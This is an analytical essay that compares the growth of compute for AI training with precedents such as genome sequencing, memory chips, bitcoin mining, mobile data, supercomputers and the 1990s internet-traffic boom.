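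Stephens and colleagues estimated from manufacturers' specifications that the world's sequencing machines could read more than 35 petabases a year (a petabase is 10^15 bases). Sixteen systems of one new model, Illumina's HiSeq X Ten, accounted for about 32 of the 35 petabases. Without them, the growth rate over the seven years to 2015 would fall from 3.3x a year to about 2.3x. Actual output was also lower than capacity, because machines do not run at full capacity all year.

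What happened next is clearest in the public archives where researchers deposit their raw data.

| Date of measurement | Quantity | Doubling time | Growth factor (per year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decade to 2015 | Sequence data produced worldwide | 7 months | 3.3x |
| October 2015 | Raw data in the public archives | 20.6 months | 1.5x |
| 2022 | Sequence Read Archive (US) | 2 years | 1.4x |
| January 2025 | European Nucleotide Archive | 45 months | 1.2x |

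The October 2015 figure is from *The International Nucleotide Sequence Database Collaboration*, a report by the archives' managers, who noted that the doubling time was already lengthening after several years of faster growth. *From molecules to genomic variations*, a review of methods for analysing genomes, gives the next figure, and *Efficient and accurate search in petabase-scale sequence repositories* (Karasikov, Mustafa and colleagues, 2025) gives the last.

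Archive deposits are an imperfect guide to world output. In 2015 the American archive held only 3.6 petabases, a tenth of what the world's sequencing machines could in theory read in one year, and hospitals and companies keep much of their data private. Still, the slowdown is too large to be explained by missing data alone. Stephens and colleagues expected output to approach one zettabase (a million petabases) a year by 2025 if it kept doubling every seven months. In January 2025 the European archive held a total of 108 petabases, about one nine-thousandth of that yearly figure. Output could have stayed on the seven-month trend only if almost none of it reached the archives.

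There were signs in 2015 that sequencing might grow much more slowly than the rate Stephens and colleagues had just reported. Illumina, the leading maker of sequencing machines, estimated a doubling every 12 months. Stephens and colleagues also thought that between 100 million and 2 billion people might have their genomes sequenced by 2025, up from 250,000 in 2015, which would have required growth of 1.8x to 2.5x a year.

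### How the choice of years changes the ranking

Epoch measured the growth of mobile phones and genome sequencing over seven years and of solar power over nine. The table instead shows the fastest growth in each series over one, five and ten years. For AI's largest training runs, it uses OpenAI's 2018 estimate and Epoch's average for frontier models.

| Series | Best one year | Best five years | Best ten years |
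|---|---|---|---|
| World phone subscriptions per head | 2.8x (1980–81) | 2.0x (1980–85) | 1.8x (1980–90) |
| The same, leaving out 1980 | 2.3x (1984–85) | 1.9x (1983–88) | 1.7x (1981–91) |
| US phone subscribers | 2.5x (1985–86) | 1.9x (1985–90) | 1.6x (1985–95) |
| Solar capacity added per year | 2.5x (2007–08) | 1.8x (2006–11) | 1.6x (2001–11) |
| Solar capacity installed | 1.7x (2007–08) | 1.6x (2007–12) | 1.5x (2003–13) |
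| Sequence data produced | No yearly data | No yearly data | 3.3x (decade to 2015) |
| AI's largest training runs | Too few models | 11.5x (2012–17) | 5.3x (average for 2010–24) |

Compute for the largest AI training runs grew fastest over both five and ten years, by a wide margin over phones and solar. The order of the others is less certain. Phones beat solar additions over one year only if the series includes 1980, when the world total consisted only of Finland's subscriptions. Over five years, phones are still ahead in their best window, but from 1985 to 1990 world subscriptions per head grew 1.7x a year, less than the 1.8x a year for solar additions in their best five years.

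Searching for the best years also favours series that are noisy or start small, and this applies to AI as much as to the rest. OpenAI's 11.5x benefits from both, since it starts from a small experiment and ends on an outlier. The growth of 5x a year since 2020 starts from a much larger base and is still more than twice the rate of phones or solar in their best five years.

### The ranking with AI's industry total

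Epoch's three precedents are industry totals, whereas AI's largest training runs are single projects, so it is fairer to compare each precedent with the most similar industry-wide measure of AI.

| Precedent | Growth factor in Epoch's comparison | Closest industry-wide AI measure | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones (a count) | 2x | Number of AI chips sold per quarter, 2024 to 2025 | 1.2x |
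| Solar power (watts) | 1.5x | Rated power of AI chips sold per quarter, 2024 to 2025 | 2.0x |
| Genome sequencing (bases read) | 3.3x | Installed AI computing capacity, 2022 to 2025 | 3.3x |

AI is no longer clearly first when compared with mobile phones, solar power and genome sequencing. It grew more slowly than phones in number of units, faster than solar in watts, and as fast as sequencing in performance. The unit count understates AI because the chip generation changed that year. The tie with sequencing overstates AI's growth, since growth in the computing power of chips sold has slowed to 2.5x a year, and the older Nvidia series gives only 2.3x a year for installed capacity since 2019. Over that longer period, AI ranks second to sequencing and slightly ahead of phones in their best five years. In its best single year, 2023, AI is again ahead of phones and solar, because the computing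 power of chips sold grew about 6x.

The growth of AI compute is closer to that of solar than it appears in the table. All the AI chips sold through 2025 would draw about 30 GW at full load, and the world's solar capacity passed that level in 2010. Annual solar additions grew 2.1x in 2010 and 1.75x in 2011, so the two industries expanded at about the same rate when they were of similar size in gigawatts. However, a gigawatt of AI chips costs far more than a gigawatt of solar panels, and AI chips do more computation per watt each year.

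Epoch AI's 2024 study also projected that the total power capacity of American AI data centres could grow from 3 GW at the end of 2023 to about 30 GW by 2030. That is 47% a year, almost exactly the rate it gave for solar. The projection was cautious, based largely on what utilities and analysts expected, and AI's demand for power has since grown faster. Even so, the study expected training runs to grow 4x a year while the industry's power supply grew about 1.5x a year.

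From 2005 to 2016, the capacity of the world's largest solar plant grew faster than the solar industry's yearly additions, as AI's largest training runs have outgrown their industry. The largest plant's capacity rose from about 6 megawatts to about 1,500, or 1.65x a year, while yearly additions grew 1.44x a year. From 2016 to 2025 the largest plant's capacity grew only 1.2x a year, to about 8,400 megawatts, and the industry as a whole grew faster.

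## Memory chips, bitcoin mining and mobile data

Memory bits, bytes of traffic and bitcoin calculations resemble FLOP more than phone counts do. By such measures, the AI industry's growth has precedents. World output of transistors in the late 1960s, flash memory in the 2000s and bitcoin mining from 2014 to 2020 each grew about 3x a year or more for at least five years. Installed AI computing capacity grew 3.3x a year from 2022 to 2025. AI differs from these industries mainly in its size and in how much of its growth comes from higher spending.

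### Transistors and DRAM

Computer chips consist mostly of transistors, which are tiny electronic switches. Hutcheson (2006), in *Moore's Law and the race to the bottom*, estimated how many the world made each year from 1955 to 2006. Output rose from 2.5 billion in 1965 to 907 billion in 1970, or 3.3x a year. In 1969 it grew 4.1x, and the industry made nearly three times as many transistors as in all earlier years combined. AI's best recent year was 2025, when the computing capacity added was twice what existed at the start of the year, a little below the 1969 ratio for transistors.

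The date of the transistor boom is uncertain. Gordon Moore, the Intel co-founder after whom Moore's law is named, wrote in *Moore's Law at 40* (2006) that the years in which the industry made more transistors than had ever existed before were in the 1970s. In Hutcheson's data, those years run from 1967 to 1970. Both accounts contain several years of growth well above 2x. Moore also estimated in a 2003 talk that yearly output had risen 300-million-fold in about 35 years, or roughly 1.8x a year. Hutcheson's figures for 1968 to 2002 give 1.6x a year, mainly because they start from a level about 30 times higher.

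Growth then slowed to about 1.5x a year from 1970 to 2006. This rate may be slightly too low, because Hutcheson's tables for 2005 and 2006 show more transistors in one type of memory chip than in all chips together. Hutcheson later estimated 2014 output at 250 billion billion transistors, a figure repeated in Motherboard's *When transistors cost a buck apiece*. Output therefore grew about 1.7x a year from 1955 to 2014.

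DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is a type of memory chip that holds the data a computer is working on and loses it when the power goes off. Hutcheson lists the number of DRAM bits sold each year from 1971, when the market was worth $13 million. That number at least doubled in ten of the thirteen years to 1984, and in none of the next twenty-two.

| Period | Growth factor of DRAM bits (per year) | Source |
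|---|---|---|
| 1971 to 1976 | 2.7x | Hutcheson |
| 1971 to 1984 | 2.3x | Hutcheson |
| 1984 to 2006 | 1.6x | Hutcheson |
| 1995 to 2005 | 1.67x | IC Insights |
| 2005 to 2015 (last year forecast) | 1.43x | IC Insights |
| 2016 | 1.40x | IC Insights |
| 2017 | 1.20x | IC Insights |

The figures for 1995 to 2015 come from *Market Dynamics, Technology Hurdles Reduce DRAM Bit Volume Growth* (2015) and those for 2016 and 2017 from *Are the Major DRAM Suppliers Stunting DRAM Demand?* (2018), both by the market research firm IC Insights. Hutcheson's data show growth of 1.65x a year from 1995 to 2005, which agrees closely with IC Insights' figures for those years.

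Both demand and supply factors slowed the growth of DRAM. *A New Era for DRAM Bit Volume Growth* (IC Insights, 2014) attributes the slowdown to weak sales of personal computers and a lack of new operating systems that needed more memory. On the supply side, *Memory* (Bauer, Burghardt and colleagues, 2016) describes how smaller circuits became harder and more expensive to make. A leading-edge factory cost about $1.7 billion in 2001 and as much as $10 billion by the mid-2010s. Losses and bankruptcies left more than 90% of the DRAM market to three companies, which put profits ahead of expansion.

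### Flash memory

NAND is a type of flash memory, which keeps its data without power. It stores photos, music and files in phones, memory cards and solid-state drives. *Inflection Points* (Wong, 2013), an industry conference presentation, gives compound growth in NAND bits of 112% a year (2.12x) from 2000 to 2017. The figures for about the last four years are forecasts.

Growth of 2.12x a year for seventeen years is a 350,000-fold increase, and most of it came early. Bauer and colleagues provide enough detail to reconstruct growth from 2008 to 2015. Manufacturers make chips on discs of silicon called wafers, so total bits equal the number of wafers times the bits on each. Over those seven years, the number of NAND wafers rose 1.86-fold and the bits per wafer rose about 13-fold, so total bits rose 24-fold, or 1.57x a year.

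If NAND grew roughly 1.5x a year from 2015 to 2017, Wong's total implies growth of about 3x a year from 2000 to 2008. This calculation mixes two sources and relies on a forecast, but any plausible rate for 2015 to 2017 gives nearly the same answer. Flash memory therefore grew almost as fast as installed AI capacity has recently, and for longer. But its revenue was only $0.9 billion in 2001 and $11.8 billion in 2008, while AI chip sales reached $51 billion in a single quarter of 2025.

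Very little of the growth in memory came from making more wafers. NAND wafer output grew 1.09x a year from 2008 to 2015. DRAM wafer output fell 15% over the same years, but the number of DRAM bits rose more than sixfold because each wafer held many more.

### How much of the growth came from spending

About three quarters of the growth in compute for AI's largest training runs came from extra spending and the rest from cheaper performance. The same method works for memory, with revenue as the measure of spending. Bauer and colleagues put NAND revenue at $0.9 billion in 2001 and $32.0 billion in 2014, which is growth of 1.32x a year. With bits growing 2.12x a year, the share due to spending is

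ln 1.32 / ln 2.12 = 0.27 / 0.75 = 37%

Only a little over a third of the growth in flash memory came from buyers spending more, and the rest came from the falling price per bit.

This calculation could mislead because it compares revenue for 2001 to 2014 with bits for 2000 to 2017, and a whole industry with AI's largest single projects. The table shows the same calculation with matching years and adds DRAM, transistors and AI's industry-wide chip sales.

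| Series | Period | Growth in quantity (per year) | Growth in spending (per year) | Share due to spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's largest training runs | Recent years, not fully matched | 5.2x | 3.5x | 76% |
| AI chips sold | Third quarters, 2024 to 2025 | 2.9x | 1.8x | 55% |
| NAND flash | 2008 to 2015 | 1.57x | 1.16x | 32% |
| DRAM | 1971 to 1984 | 2.3x | 1.5x | 51% |
| DRAM | 1995 to 2005 | 1.65x | 0.98x | Below zero |
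| DRAM | 2000 to 2014 | 1.47x | 1.03x | 9% |
| DRAM | 2001 to 2014 | 1.47x | 1.11x | 28% |
| All transistors | 1965 to 1970 | 3.3x | 1.1x | 9% |

Matching the years hardly changes the result for NAND, which falls from 37% to 32%. For DRAM the choice of years matters much more. Revenue rose from $11.7 billion in 2001 to $46.2 billion in 2014, but 2001 was the bottom of a slump. In 2000 DRAM revenue had been $28.9 billion, and starting there cuts the share due to spending from 28% to 9%. (For the two periods that end in 2014, the bits come from Hutcheson up to 2005 and from IC Insights after that.)

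AI still differs from these industries, but by less than the comparison of three quarters with one third suggests. Across the whole AI industry, spending accounted for 55% of the growth in the computing power of chips sold, in a year when a new generation of chips gave buyers unusually good value. The share was similar in DRAM's first thirteen years, at 51%, or about 42% after adjusting for the high inflation of the time. A young industry can raise its sales quickly because it is still finding customers, and in both cases much of the growth came from rising sales. The transistor boom of the late 1960s is the clearest exception. Output grew 3.3x a year while revenue grew only 1.1x, because the average price of a transistor fell from 79 cents to about a third of a cent in five years.

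Revenue is also an imperfect measure of an industry's effort to expand. In 1985 DRAM revenue fell by 59% while the number of bits sold rose by 40%. IC Insights reports that in 2017 revenue rose by 77% and bits by only 20%, because a shortage raised the price per bit by 47%. Similarly, spending on AI chips includes the large profits of Nvidia and its suppliers. If competition reduced those profits, compute could keep growing for a while with little growth in spending.

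Sales of all flash memory rose from $35 million in 1990 to $20.3 billion in 2006, or 49% a year. Yinug (2007), in *The Rise of the Flash Memory Market*, gave a figure of 63% a year for 1991 to 2006, but that is the simple average of the yearly percentages, which overstates compound growth when growth varies widely from year to year. Sales at least doubled in five of those years, most recently in 2000, and then fell by 29% the next year.

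AI hardware has not been getting cheaper unusually fast. The price of a bit of DRAM fell by an average of 33% a year from 1978 to 2012, according to IC Insights, so each dollar bought 1 / 0.67 = 1.49 times as many bits as the year before. The performance per dollar of AI chips improved by the same 1.49x a year from 2023 to 2025. (The DRAM figure would be slightly higher if adjusted for inflation.) AI therefore differs from DRAM in how fast its buyers have increased their spending. The fall in DRAM's price slowed to 3% a year from 2012 to 2017, which shows that even a 34-year trend can end.

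Memory makers never had to sustain spending growth like AI's for long. Combined DRAM and NAND revenue was $78 billion in 2014. TechInsights' *McClean Report March 2025* (2025) puts sales of all memory chips at $169 billion in 2024, up 76% from 2023. Over the decade, sales grew only about 1.08x a year on average.

### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin mining is the only large computing industry that has grown several-fold a year for longer than AI has since 2020. Miners compete to add the next block of transactions to the currency's shared record. To win, a miner's computer has to find a number that gives a result below a set target when it is combined with the block's data and put through a scrambling formula. There is no shortcut, so the machines guess. Each guess is called a hash, and the network's hash rate is the number of guesses per second.

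Hashes cannot be sensibly converted into FLOP, so only their growth rates are comparable. Almost any program can use a FLOP, but a hash is a fixed recipe of thousands of simple steps on whole numbers, and its result is useless outside mining. Because the recipe never changes, engineers can build it directly into a chip, and such a chip cannot train an AI model. Mining machines also need little memory and hardly have to communicate, because each guess is independent of the others, while the chips in a training run exchange data constantly.

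Nobody counts the guesses directly. The network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks, about every two weeks, to keep the average time between blocks near ten minutes, as Cook (2026), in *Bitcoin mining difficulty*, explains. A block takes on average 2^32 guesses (about 4.3 billion) times the difficulty, so

hash rate = difficulty × 2^32 / 600 seconds

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) gives a difficulty of 145.09 trillion on 27 November 2026. That corresponds to 1.04e21 hashes per second.

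| Date | Hashes per second | Growth factor since the previous row (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 7e6 | |
| September 2010 | 1.2e10 | About 80x |
| May 2014 | 6e16 | About 70x |
| May 2020 | 1.2e20 | 3.5x |
| October 2025 | 1.12e21 | 1.5x |
| November 2026 | 1.04e21 | 0.9x |

The first row uses the lowest difficulty setting, which was bitcoin's starting point. The figures for 2010 and 2020 come from *The cost of Bitcoin mining has never really increased* (2020), which reports a rise from 10^15 to 10^25 hashes a day. The 2014 figure is an estimate from *On The Longest Chain Rule and Programmed Self-Destruction of Crypto Currencies* (2014), which assumes 120,000 mining machines, each computing half a trillion hashes per second. The same paper found that the hash rate had increased 1,000-fold in the previous twelve months.

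Bitcoin's hash rate grew an average of 6.2x a year over almost eighteen years, faster than the compute of AI's largest training runs since 2020 and for three times as long. Most of that growth reflects how small the network was at the start. In September 2010, the whole network could have run on graphics cards drawing about as much power as an electric kettle. By May 2014, miners had spent several hundred million dollars on specialised machines, so growth from then on is a fairer precedent for AI. The hash rate grew an average of 3.5x a year over the next six years, slightly faster than the 3.3x for installed AI capacity and for twice as long.

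#### More efficient chips and more electricity

The hash rate equals the power miners draw times the hashes they compute per unit of energy. *The Unreasonable Fundamental Incertitudes Behind Bitcoin Mining* (2013) puts mining on ordinary processors at 4,000 watts per billion hashes per second. At that efficiency, the network of January 2009 needed about 29 watts, less than one desktop computer uses. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* estimates that miners in June 2024 used 28.2 joules per trillion hashes and 138 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average draw of 15.7 gigawatts.

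Over those fifteen years, efficiency improved about 140,000-fold and electricity use grew about 550-million-fold. On a logarithmic scale, greater electricity use accounted for 63% of the growth in hash rate and better hardware for 37%. *A System Dynamics Model of Bitcoin* (2020) assumes a lower efficiency for 2009, 0.1 million hashes per joule. Starting from that figure would reduce electricity's share only to 60%.

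Most of the efficiency gains came in the first few years, as miners moved from ordinary processors to graphics cards, then to reprogrammable chips, and in 2013 to chips that only compute hashes. *Modeling and Simulation of the Economics of Mining in the Bitcoin Market* (2016) lists a reprogrammable device that computed 800 million hashes per second on 40 watts and an early dedicated mining machine that computed 300 billion on 175 watts, or 86 times as many per joule. The switch to dedicated chips was a one-time gain. From that early dedicated machine to the network average of June 2024, efficiency improved about 1.35x a year, close to the 1.4x of AI chips.

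Bitcoin mining's growth from May 2014 to June 2024 was therefore only a little slower than AI's recent growth:

| | Bitcoin mining, 2014 to 2024 | AI chips sold, third quarters of 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 2.5x a year | 2.9x a year |
| Electric power | 1.8x a year | 2.0x a year |

The bitcoin figures are rough because they treat one early machine as typical of the whole network in 2014. Estimates of miners' electricity use also come from models rather than meter readings, and Cambridge revised its index after finding that it had overestimated consumption at times (Neumueller, 2023, *Bitcoin electricity consumption*). But an error of a factor of two at the start would change the growth rates over ten years by only about 7%. Bitcoin mining therefore kept up growth in computing and power not far below AI's for ten years, by which time it drew about half as much power as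 all the AI chips sold through 2025 would at full load.

#### Why the hash rate stopped growing

Miners earn a set number of new bitcoins per block plus small fees, however many machines compete. More machines become worth running if the price of bitcoin rises. Otherwise, each new machine only takes income from the others. *On The Longest Chain Rule* pointed this out in 2014, when the hash rate was nearly doubling each month and rapidly eroding the income of every existing machine. The industry's total income in dollars therefore limits how much electricity it can afford.

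That limit took effect after October 2025. In September, TheEnergyMag's *Bitcoin’s 7D Hashrate Hits 1 ZH/s Milestone* (2025) had reported that the bitcoin network's weekly average hashrate had reached 1e21 hashes per second, up from 7.2e20 in October 2024. By then miners earned less than $55 a day for each 1e15 hashes per second. In February 2026, after bitcoin's price had fallen from around $120,000 to below $70,000, they earned less than $30.

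EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026) reports that mining difficulty fell by about 20% from its peak on 29 October 2025 to mid-June 2026. It partly recovered later in the year, but in late November it was still 7% below the peak. Difficulty had never stayed below its peak for so long, even after China banned mining in 2021. Competition from AI may have contributed, since EconoTimes' *Bitcoin (BTC) Hash Ribbon Recovery Nears 1.1 Zettahashes Per Second* (2026) notes that miners have been shifting resources to AI data centres.

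Unlike bitcoin miners, AI developers don't compete for a fixed amount of income, and more compute can give them better products to sell, so mining is a poor guide to when AI's growth will end. But it does show that the supply of chips, sites and power can support growth of 2.5x a year for a decade if there is enough income to pay for it.

### Mobile data

Mobile data traffic began growing fast around 2007, when the iPhone went on sale, and its growth rate has since fallen with few interruptions. Cisco, which makes network equipment, estimated that world mobile data traffic nearly tripled in each of the three years to 2010. The table gives Cisco's estimates for 2010 and 2011 and, for later years, those of Ericsson, another equipment maker, which compares each third quarter with the same quarter a year earlier.

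| Year | Growth factor | Year | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 2.6x | 2018 | 1.79x |
| 2011 | 2.3x | 2019 | 1.68x |
| 2012 | 2.0x | 2020 | 1.50x |
| 2013 | 1.80x | 2021 | 1.42x |
| 2014 | 1.60x | 2022 | 1.38x |
| 2015 | 1.65x | 2023 | 1.33x |
| 2016 | 1.50x | 2024 | 1.21x |
| 2017 | 1.65x | 2025 | 1.20x |

Cisco and Ericsson disagree about some years. For 2012, Cisco estimated that traffic grew 1.7x, while Ericsson estimated that it doubled. A forecast made in 2010 by extending the recent trend of 2.6x a year to 2015 would have predicted a rise of about 120-fold. Traffic rose about 22-fold, by the estimates in the table.

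The slowdown was uneven. Growth dropped to 1.5x in 2016, then recovered to 1.79x in 2018, when cheap data plans were spreading in China and India. It has fallen in almost every year since, even though operators have built faster 5G networks. Most people who can afford a smartphone now have one, and most of the traffic is already video, which uses far more data than anything else people do on their phones.

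Extra spending explains almost none of this growth. Mobile operators' revenue rose by only a few percent a year, while traffic multiplied about 400-fold between 2011 and 2025. Customers paid roughly the same monthly bill and got more data for it. Unlike the growth of AI's largest training runs, the growth of mobile data therefore depended very little on rising spending. It still slowed, because people ran out of uses for more data at the prices on offer. Fixed-line internet traffic had slowed similarly some years earlier.

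### Record-setting supercomputers

All the series so far are industry totals. The natural comparison for AI's largest training runs is the world's fastest supercomputer at each date, which the TOP500 list has recorded twice a year since 1993. The list ranks machines by how fast they solve a large set of equations in high-precision (64-bit) arithmetic.

| List | Fastest machine | FLOP/s | Growth factor since the previous row (per year) |
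|---|---|---|---|
| June 1993 | CM-5 (US) | 6.0e10 | |
| June 1997 | ASCI Red (US) | 1.1e12 | 2.1x |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator (Japan) | 3.6e13 | 2.0x |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner (US) | 1.0e15 | 1.8x |
| June 2013 | Tianhe-2 (China) | 3.4e16 | 2.0x |
| June 2018 | Summit (US) | 1.2e17 | 1.3x |
| June 2022 | Frontier (US) | 1.1e18 | 1.7x |
| November 2025 | El Capitan (US) | 1.8e18 | 1.2x |

The record grew 1.9x a year for the first twenty years and 1.4x a year from 2013 to 2025. In its best ten years, from 2001 to 2011, it grew 2.1x a year. A single machine can raise the record by much more. The Earth Simulator was five times as fast as the previous record holder, and it then held the record for two and a half years. A long wait after a jump is normal in a series of records, and the gap in AI between Grok-3 and the next much larger training run is not unusual by this standard.

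The leading AI systems have grown faster, at 2.5x a year since 2019, but the comparison somewhat favors AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* uses theoretical peak speeds in 16-bit arithmetic, for which chip designers have been adding special circuits. Starting in 2019 also makes the growth rate higher, because it leaves out several large systems from 2017 and 2018 that were well above the later trend.

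Most of AI's lead over other supercomputers comes from higher spending. The hardware cost of the leading AI systems rose 1.9x a year, which accounts for 70% of their 2.5x annual growth in performance on a logarithmic scale. Companies paid for this increase, and the performance of their systems grew 2.7x a year, compared with 1.9x for public-sector systems. By March 2025 the hardware in xAI's Colossus had cost about $7 billion, more than ten times the price of El Capitan, the US government's fastest machine. If hardware costs had stayed flat, performance would have risen about 1.3x a year (2.5 / 1.9), close to the 1.4x annual growth in the TOP500 record since 2013.

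## Internet traffic and optical fibre in the 1990s

US internet traffic grew almost tenfold a year in 1995 and 1996, faster than the compute used in AI's largest training runs has grown since 2020. From 1997 traffic only doubled each year, but officials, executives and investors kept citing the higher rate until the end of 2000, while telecom companies built far more capacity than their customers needed. Part of the mistake was treating two years of rapid growth as a trend. Many people also confused the capacity of one company's network with the traffic of the whole internet. Forecasters could make both mistakes with AI, although in 2026 the use of AI seems to be growing faster than the capacity to run it.

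### Two exceptional years

The internet's backbones are the long-distance lines that connect its smaller networks. Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, compiled figures for the traffic on American backbones in December of each year, in terabytes (TB) per month. A terabyte is a trillion bytes.

| December | Traffic (TB per month) | Growth factor since the previous row (per year) |
|---|---|---|
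| 1990 | 1.0 | |
| 1991 | 2.0 | 2.0x |
| 1992 | 4.4 | 2.2x |
| 1993 | 8.3 | 1.9x |
| 1994 | 16.3 | 2.0x |
| 1996 | 1,500 | 9.6x |
| 1997 | 2,500 to 4,000 | 1.7x to 2.7x |
| 1998 | 5,000 to 8,000 | About 2x |
| 1999 | 10,000 to 16,000 | About 2x |
| 2000 | 20,000 to 35,000 | About 2x |

The figures up to 1994 are measurements from NSFNET, the government-funded backbone of the time. The later ones are estimates for all American backbones, and there is none for 1995. Growth from 1994 to 1996 was

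(1,500 / 16.3)^(1/2) = 9.6x a year

or a doubling about every 112 days. The change of source may exaggerate this a little. If other networks carried a third as much as NSFNET in 1994, the rate falls to 8.3x.

Internet traffic grew by an average of 2.7x to 2.8x a year over the decade, but Coffman and Odlyzko call a yearly doubling the normal rate, counting anything from 1.7x to 2.5x as a doubling. They don't treat the average as normal because traffic grew at about that rate in almost none of the ten years. Without 1995 and 1996, the average drops to between 2.0x and 2.1x. Epoch AI's figure of 3.3x a year for installed AI capacity has the same weakness, since one exceptional year, 2023, raises it.

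Coffman and Odlyzko suggest four causes for the spurt. Web browsers had become easy enough for ordinary people to use. Customers of older online services, such as AOL and CompuServe, moved onto the internet. Web pages with pictures replaced plain text, which raised a connected user's data rate from a few hundred bits a second to a few thousand. Flat monthly fees roughly tripled the time people spent online. These were mostly one-time changes, and they had little effect on institutions that were already well connected. Traffic from the internet to the University of Waterloo in Canada and traffic on Michigan's academic network both about doubled each year throughout the period.

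The internet could grow a hundredfold in two years because it was still tiny and could use the telephone system's existing lines. Coffman and Odlyzko think it likely that the network AT&T used just to control and bill its long-distance calls carried more data than NSFNET did at its peak. By 2000 the internet was close to overtaking voice calls as the main user of long-distance lines, so it no longer had a much larger network to expand into.

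### The claim that traffic doubled every 100 days

The best-known version of the growth claim appeared in April 1998, in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *The Emerging Digital Economy*, which states that internet traffic had been doubling every 100 days, or growing about 12.5x a year. The report's endnotes cite a 1997 white paper by Inktomi, a software company, and that paper cited UUNet, one of the largest backbone companies and by then part of WorldCom. An Associated Press story nevertheless presented the figure as the government's own finding.

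Odlyzko (2010), in *off-topic*, a message to a mailing list of network engineers, reports that the white paper attributed the figure to Mike O'Dell, UUNet's chief scientist. Odlyzko explained in a later message that, in the years that followed, O'Dell and John Sidgmore, another of the company's leaders, were mostly describing the capacity of UUNet's own network, not the traffic on it or the internet as a whole. Sidgmore said at a 1998 conference that UUNet was gaining market share while the rest of the industry grew more slowly. When the engineer Bob Lucky asked him there about the growth of traffic, Sidgmore answered with the growth of capacity, and neither seems to have noticed the difference.

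UUNet measured capacity as speed times distance, so a 1,000-mile line counted ten times as much as a 100-mile line of the same speed. O'Dell (2000) wrote in a November email that the data customers sent into the network doubled every year, but that capacity had to double "every 4 months or so", or grow eightfold a year, to keep up. O'Dell called this a simple result from graph theory, the mathematics of networks.

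That relationship could not have lasted long. The capacity a network needs, in these units, is its traffic times the average distance the data travel, divided by the share of capacity in use. If traffic doubles and capacity grows eightfold each year, distance divided by the share in use must quadruple each year, or grow 64-fold in three years. Distances within one country are limited, so most of that increase would have to come from lines left idle or held in reserve.

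People who were there disagree about what O'Dell said. Jessica Yu, who had worked at UUNet, told Odlyzko that she remembered presentations about traffic but believed they covered only UUNet's own. Other engineers, and by one account O'Dell too, remembered a claim of doubling every nine months, but Odlyzko knew of no written record of it. UUNet, as well as the press, contributed to the confusion. In September 2000 its chief operating officer, Kevin Boyne, said that internet usage had doubled every three months for five years.

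In October 1998, *The Size and Growth Rate of the Internet* (Coffman and Odlyzko) put traffic growth at about 100% a year, but this correction had little effect. *Internet growth* (Odlyzko) cites two prominent people who repeated the higher rate afterwards. Reed Hundt, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, wrote that data traffic had doubled every 90 days in 1999. In 2000 James Crowe, the head of the fibre company Level 3, told financial analysts that traffic was doubling every three or four months, and offered this as proof that the supply of American fibre could not meet demand within the next few years.

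Many engineers knew the claim was false. In 2010 Odlyzko summarised what members of the mailing list remembered. Those who had joined small, fast-growing companies in the late 1990s tended to believe the claim because it matched their own experience. One had seen a company's traffic rise a thousandfold in two years. Veterans of the large networks could tell from the traffic they exchanged with UUNet that the claim was false, but they did not say so in public. Some kept quiet out of loyalty to a small profession. The claim was also useful to them, because nobody examined expansion plans closely while the internet was thought to be growing so fast.

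At the end of 2000 Odlyzko met the managers of AT&T's internet service, who had been telling customers that internet traffic grew 10x a year. AT&T's own traffic was growing about 4x a year and its market share was doubling, whereas 10x growth in total traffic would have meant that it was losing more than half its share every year. Many at the meeting seemed disappointed to learn that their share was rising, partly because a falling share had been a good argument for a larger budget.

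### Checking the rate by extrapolation

Anyone could have tested the claim with a short calculation, which Odlyzko sets out. A doubling every three months is a factor of 16 a year. Over the six years from the end of 1994 to the end of 2000, traffic would have grown by

16^6 = 16.8 million

NSFNET carried about 15 TB a month at the start, so the backbones would have carried about 250 million TB a month by the end. With 500 million users, a generous estimate for the whole world, each user would have averaged half a terabyte a month, or about 1.5 million bits a second, day and night.

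Most people then connected through modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits a second. They were typically online for less than an hour a day and received about 5,000 bits a second while connected, or roughly 200 bits a second averaged over the whole day. The claim therefore implied more than 7,000 times the traffic that a typical user generated. A doubling every four months, or 8x a year, would still imply about 24,000 bits a second for each user, close to the top speed of a modem running all day.

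Some people defended the claim by saying it applied to capacity. Odlyzko checked that version the same way. The backbone of 1994 had a little more than two cross-country lines, each carrying 45 million bits a second. Growth by a factor of 17 million would have turned it into more than 600,000 lines of the fastest kind then in common use, far more than all the fibre in the ground could carry.

Coffman and Odlyzko give an older example of the same error. The number of modems in the United States grew about 60% a year from 1965 to 1970, when it passed 150,000. At that rate the country would have had about 200 billion modems by 2000.

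### Capacity and use on two transatlantic links

The belief that traffic would soon fill any new line made the claim easier to accept. In May 1998 JANET, the British academic network, doubled the capacity of its link to the United States from 45 to 90 million bits a second. JANET's published daily totals, which Coffman and Odlyzko checked, show that traffic on working days rose by only about a fifth in the first two weeks, and average utilisation on those days fell from nearly 60% to about a third. A press release had seemed to confirm the belief by announcing that afternoon usage had already passed 80 million bits a second.

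The link between the United States and SWITCH, the Swiss academic network, provides a longer record. From May 1996 to February 2001, its traffic grew 1.88x a year and its capacity 2.65x. Overall, traffic rose about 20-fold and capacity about 100-fold, so the share of capacity in use fell by a factor of five. The link was badly congested in late 1998, when it lost more than 20% of data packets at busy times. SWITCH then tripled its capacity, and traffic jumped 42% between November and January. Traffic growth then returned to roughly its usual rate, which suggests that there had been some pent-up demand and that one expansion was enough to meet it.

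Networks can have low utilisation for good reasons. Users value quick responses, which require spare capacity at busy moments, and operators have to add capacity in large steps. Even so, a traffic forecast based on the growth of SWITCH's capacity would have been five times too high by 2001.

### The glut and the crash

Odlyzko argues that the 100-day claim helped to inflate the prices of optical-networking shares, because a company that sells capacity is unlikely to fail if demand always exceeds supply. Telecom companies and their equipment makers raised huge sums on that expectation. According to Coffman and Odlyzko, the crash of 2000 came when investors realised that the capacity installed and under construction greatly exceeded the traffic. The crash left unused fibre in the ground and many companies bankrupt.

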